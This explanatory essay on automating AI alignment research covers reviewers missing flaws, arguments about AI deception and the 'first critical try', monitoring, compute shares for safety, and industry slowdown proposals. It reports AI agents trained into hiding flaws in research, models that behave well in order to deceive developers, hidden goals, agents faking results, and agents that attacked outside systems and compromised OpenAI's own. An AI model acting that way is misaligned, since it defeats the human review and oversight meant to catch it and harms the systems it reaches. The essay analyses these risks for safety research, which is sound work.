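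| | Flawed papers written | Papers rejected | Papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 270 | 730 | 30 (4%) |
| Training hides flaws | 300 | 120 | 880 | 180 (20%) |
| Training removes flaws | 150 | 120 | 880 | 30 (3%) |

Reviewers reject fewer papers than before whether training has removed flaws or hidden them, and in either case they would naturally conclude that the agents have improved. Real training would probably do some of both, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how much of each.

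If an overall safety assessment depends on ten of the accepted papers, chosen at random, the chance that all ten are sound is about 66 percent before training. It falls to about 10 percent if training hides flaws.

### When trial and error comes too late

In most sciences, a flawed paper that gets past reviewers does limited damage. Other researchers try to build on it, their experiments fail, and eventually someone works out why. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are fairly easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are harder to verify. Fields also don't always become more reliable over time. At any given moment, researchers might not know whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

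The lack of second chances is central to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months with a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained all the simple ideas that really work. With a century and unlimited attempts, they could write the textbook themselves. But they have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker AI before then, but if that try fails, nobody will be left to learn from it.

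Christiano agrees that people have to get the first critical try right. But he says Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can, because researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and find out what fixes them. He thinks the lack of second chances is mainly a problem for institutions. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

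Much depends on how many of the serious problems appear early. Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway through the problems that superintelligence will cause, around half the others will first appear after AI has started to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce those later problems in the laboratory beforehand, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones.

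Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they don't solve it, the later problems hardly matter, because deception alone would be fatal. If they do solve it, they can then study the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that the later problems are out of reach. But researchers would have to know that they had solved deception, which means ruling out a hidden flaw, and that is the kind of checking people are worst at.

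### Correct proofs and understood ones

Mathematicians can check AI-written research almost without relying on human judgement. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications once the grid gets large.

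Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, and Lean accepted them. An agent's persuasive style can't affect the result, and Lean rejects unfamiliar mistakes just as it rejects familiar ones. Lean can also check far more proofs than people can read, including proofs that nobody understands. People mainly have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is much easier than checking the whole proof.

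Safety researchers can't simply copy this method. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines an AI that gives someone a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for them. Every step might be valid, but the proof depends on assumptions about what the person values, and most people don't understand their own values well enough to know whether those assumptions are right. A proof that a model is safe would need a formal definition of "safe", and people would still have to make the difficult judgement of which definition to use. Proofs are more useful for narrower claims, for example that a program will never send data to an unapproved address.

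Even in mathematics, people can have a correct result without understanding it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark.

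A proof that nobody understands still shows that a theorem is true, but alignment researchers usually need to know more than whether a result is correct. Suppose an agent finds a training method that makes Agent N+1 pass every honesty test, but nobody knows why it works. Even if the result is correct, the developer has to decide whether the method will work in situations that nobody has tested, and later whether it will work on Agent N+2. Someone who understood the method could make a reasoned prediction instead of just extrapolating from the tests.

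### Which research people can test

Carlsmith divides research according to how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate empirical research with experiments, and formal research with mathematics or logic. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. One conceptual question is whether a safety strategy would work against a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Einstein's theory of relativity changed physicists' concepts of space and time, but it wasn't conceptual research by this definition, because other physicists could test its predictions.

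Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because it resembles research in physics or biology, which people have a good record of evaluating, and because companies will have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at such work. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research because it resembles philosophy and political debate, where people often can't settle their disagreements. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human work in their field is good, so a company would have to decide who the top human experts are before claiming that its AI matches them.

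*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) instead divides the work by its purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have some idea of what they are aiming for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI more aligned, for example by checking its training data for material that would teach it bad habits. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

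The two divisions can classify the same task differently. Researchers usually design benchmarks as part of their experimental work, and Carlsmith's definition would make this task empirical if further experiments could show whether the benchmark was any good. Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual, because AI could plausibly learn to do the rest of empirical research without learning to design good measures. The evidence so far supports that reasoning. Agents have raised scores on benchmarks that people designed, but when Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent design a test of research ability on its own, the test was far too easy.

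Cotton-Barratt's division is more useful for predicting which jobs AI will take over soon, and Carlsmith's for deciding how far to trust the results. Cotton-Barratt also points out a danger in having agents optimise an alignment score. Developers might be better at making AI aligned than at measuring whether it is. If so, optimising their best measure could do more harm than following their best judgement about how to train the AI.

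Conceptual research is hard to avoid entirely. Carlsmith says even a safety case for the first expert-level automated researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment, since the AI could then work out how to automate the rest safely. This also suggests that conceptual research won't be an easy place to start.

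Carlsmith would start with empirical research and use it to make progress on conceptual research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how well different kinds of AI help people judge difficult questions, or on how an AI's behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. People could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run on questions like those in philosophy, because there are no agreed answers to check the verdicts against.

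### Finding out what reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, which they treat as open research problems. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that they can't. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what causes models to be honest or dishonest. But if those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent might learn only to predict their results.

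Some people expect this problem to go away as developers train AI on a wider range of checkable tasks. They point out that AI has become good at writing, which has no clear criteria of success. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are fairly good at judging writing, so developers could train on those judgements directly. AI's progress at writing is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on tasks where human judgement is consistently wrong. To know whether a skill has carried over to such a task, developers would need either a good theory of how AI generalises or a reliable way to judge the task itself. If they could judge it reliably, they would have much less need to train on other tasks instead.

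Another proposal is to test agents on finished research they haven't seen. Developers would take the notes, code and meeting records from a project that ended after the agent's training data was collected, then have the agent continue from partway through. They could compare its conclusions with what the human researchers found. They could also have non-experts solve such problems with AI help, and see which ways of organising and reviewing the work most often lead to the right answer. Older models would have more unseen projects to work on.

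This would test research judgement much more directly than a benchmark of short questions. But developers need projects with known answers, and researchers are more likely to have settled the questions that experiments can answer. An agent could do well on those and badly on the questions that remain open. If the human researchers reached a wrong conclusion and nobody has noticed, an agent that reached the right one would lose marks.

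If an agent condensed 1,000 papers into ten new studies, people could use the same 12,000 hours of reviewing to spend 1,200 hours on each study. But the agent's score would depend on how well it preserved the original conclusions, right or wrong. In the example where training hides flaws, the agent would have to preserve the conclusions of all 180 flawed papers to get a perfect score. Still, the condensed studies would be new research, and people would have time to repeat their experiments, which might expose some of the mistakes.

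None of these three methods measures how many flaws reviewers miss in the agents' actual papers. To estimate that, one team could have an agent hide errors in papers, and a second team could use AI to help find them. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can work out what share the second team caught and which kinds it missed.

The result is accurate only if reviewers catch the agents' own flaws about as often as they catch planted errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted errors and reject 120 of the agents' 1,000 real papers. The developer would estimate that about 133 papers were flawed and that 13 of these were accepted, or 1.5 percent of the 880 accepted papers. But if the agents' own flaws are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 40 percent of them, then 180 of the accepted papers are flawed, or about 20 percent.

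Errors planted by people would probably be too familiar to give a good estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. It would be better to tell the newly trained agents to plant errors that are as hard to find as possible. Developers could repeat this with the same reviewers after each round of training. If the reviewers caught fewer and fewer errors, the agents would be getting better at writing convincing mistakes, and developers would have a good reason to distrust a rising acceptance rate. This is probably the best remedy to try first, because developers can do it now without a theory of how AI generalises.

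## Whether safety work can keep pace with AI development

Careful review takes time, and the next model may be ready before the review is finished. An agent that can run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making AI more capable, and companies use their agents for both. If capability research speeds up more than safety research, the developer will be able to build Agent N+1 before anyone knows how to make it safe.

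### Why capability research may gain more

Agents can usually score capability research with a benchmark, but much safety research ends in a judgement that no benchmark can settle. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, so agents may become good at capability research before the less measurable parts of safety research.

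Suppose that agents do a share *p* of the research *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 60 percent of safety research ten times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, safety research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If they do 85 percent of capability research ten times as fast, the factor is 1/(0.15 + 0.085), or about 4.3. If each generation of AI used to need a year of each kind of research, safety research would now take about five and a half months and capability research less than three. Safety research would be faster than before, but the developer would have to wait about 2.7 months for it to finish or go ahead without it.

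The shares of work that agents can do, 60 percent of safety research and 85 percent of capability research, are invented, and the whole gap in speed comes from the difference between them. Safety research would keep pace if agents could do 85 percent of it too, or if people did their 40 percent about 2.3 times as fast. Hiring could speed up the human share, but only for work that people can divide up. Ten people can read a pile of papers faster than one, but they won't necessarily work out sooner what the papers imply. Faster agents would widen the gap. If they worked instantly, safety research would go 2.5 times as fast and capability research 6.7 times.

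The example also leaves out computing power, which could favour safety. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If agents multiply research labour by ten and computing power stays the same, AI development becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If safety research depends less on computing power, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power, the same extra labour would make it about 6.3 times as fast. Safety research would then speed up more than AI development.

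Researchers disagree about how much limited computing power would slow AI progress. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks it might not slow an explosion in AI software until the late stages. The research group Epoch AI argues that an acceleration in software alone would stall if progress requires both more labour and more computing power. If Epoch AI is right, safety research has a better chance of keeping up, at least in the work that AI agents can do.

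### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that agents run in parallel and start other agents. The total can therefore grow quickly without anyone learning more. If a researcher runs four agents overnight and discards everything they produce, the agents' running time still counts toward the figure.

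OpenAI published new figures on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher each day. The median researcher's use of agents would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day in October, up from OpenAI's mid-August figure of just over $600.

People with fast agents take on extra tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing, so even a real gain in speed can overstate progress. METR (2026) therefore surveyed people about the value of their work separately from its speed. Counts of code can also overstate progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that each line was as good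 and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

OpenAI's success rates are closer to a measure of progress. In March, agents finished 23 percent of delegated tasks without human intervention when the work would take a person two to four hours, and by October the rate was 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents have surely improved, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate.

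Agents are also much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with a common way of forecasting how long a task agents can manage. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times what agents managed inside OpenAI. This is a good reason not to read benchmark scores as predictions of how agents will perform in everyday research.

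People still make most of the decisions. In OpenAI's September breakdown, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote, and researchers who spoke to the company for the November account still criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The human share of capability research may therefore be shrinking even in coming up with ideas, where it seemed safest.

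### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best outside evidence about progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

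Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

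Tadepalli thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If agents made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which would also have sped up progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli means computing power for testing ideas. On a simple reading of the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if METR is right, and to less than 1.45 times if Tadepalli is.

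Either would be a large change for one year. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

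METR's estimate covers capabilities. Safety research has no comparable index, so nobody can say whether it has also doubled its pace. Human oversight offers one of the few clues. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, also reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these go to a person. If the agents do twice as much next year and people still read 50 transcripts a week, people will see half as large a share of the flagged ones.

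### How much goes to safety

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but reportedly never delivered it. The promise was for a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 percent of the total.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power in the week of July 13–20. Anthropic cautions that this figure understates its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models. That is a fair point about researchers reading transcripts, but less so about automated safety research, which relies on computing power.

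Competing companies may not use their best AI for safety work, because time an agent spends looking for hidden goals could go toward building the next model. The company alone gives up that progress, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Companies do have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice and dislike, such as an agent faking its results, but that reason doesn't extend to faults customers can't see.

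At present, though, more safety work would slow capability research only slightly. Suppose Anthropic doubled safety's share of computing power from 6 to 12 percent, reducing capability research's share from 94 to 88 percent. In Greenblatt's model, capability research would slow by about 3 percent if labour stayed the same. A company that calls safety its priority could accept that even in a close race. It would also need to move some of its agents' time and some of its best researchers to safety, which the calculation leaves out.

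The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of its riskiest work. The system monitors current agents, which is a different task from working out how to align future ones.

OpenAI has also been losing experienced people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams there. If human judgement sets the pace of safety research, more AI agents won't make up for these losses.

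### What OpenAI's pause did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its training after agents attacked outside systems and compromised OpenAI's own. On July 20 it shut down the service it used to train agents, then restored it with tight restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. For two weeks OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and most of the computing power still used for its new Astra models went to testing safeguards. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

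On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell another 59.2 percent, while the amount used for other models rose 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the decline. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent.

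OpenAI concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company introduces new controls. Restrictions on one model can therefore delay that model without slowing the company much. The company could use the spare processors for safety experiments, but the restrictions don't require it to.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after a pause so short that critics could say it achieved little. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the pause, arguing that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay and that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Her approach is sensible, but it makes the value of a pause depend on the standards. If they cover only security and monitoring, a company can meet them in weeks without learning much about whether its model has hidden goals.

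### The case for slowing down, and two replies

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety bars, standards a developer must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards.

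The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks that this is an odd view to hear from the man who runs research at the company shipping fastest. In the essay where he expresses it, Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the forefront. His position is coherent if he thinks that everyone should slow down together and that OpenAI shouldn't fall far behind in the meantime. But every company could hold that position, and then none of them would slow down much.

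Safety standards that outsiders enforce would have a clear advantage over a company's own, because a company in a race has a reason to interpret its evidence in its own favor, even if it is trying to be honest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

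#### Rivals would continue

A company that stops alone loses ground, and the world may be no safer if a less careful competitor takes the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Anthropic says it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

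This is a strong argument against one company stopping for years, but a much weaker one against stopping for a few weeks to fix a serious problem, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer.

If companies agreed to slow down together, they would need a way to check on each other, and OpenAI's experience suggests that watching one model isn't enough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their processor use and publish the totals. In the paper's example, an agreement reduces capability research from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers. The company would keep its processors and could still earn money from them.

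This would directly address the problem of idle processors moving to other models. Companies could cheat by labelling capability research as something else, and Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their scheme wouldn't withstand determined cheating. They think more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent of computing power. Someone would also have to decide what counts as capability research, which is hard when a better training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

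#### Safety research needs stronger models

Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. For example, reading a model's reasoning became a useful way to catch misbehaviour only after companies built models that reason in writing. If companies had stopped advancing AI earlier, researchers would have had less to study and weaker agents to help them.

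The same example also counts against hurrying. AI progress made this method possible, but it has also made OpenAI's newer models harder to monitor with it. Researchers need time to use each generation of models before the next one changes which methods work.

A better version of the reply concerns when to slow down. Suppose a company can delay for only six months in total. If it stops before agents can help, it gets six months' worth of safety research. If it waits until agents make the research 2.2 times as fast, it gets about thirteen months' worth. That favours saving some of the delay for later, as long as the later agents are still trustworthy enough to help and the company actually stops. But a company can give the same reason for waiting at every generation of agents, and their work may become harder to check each time it waits.
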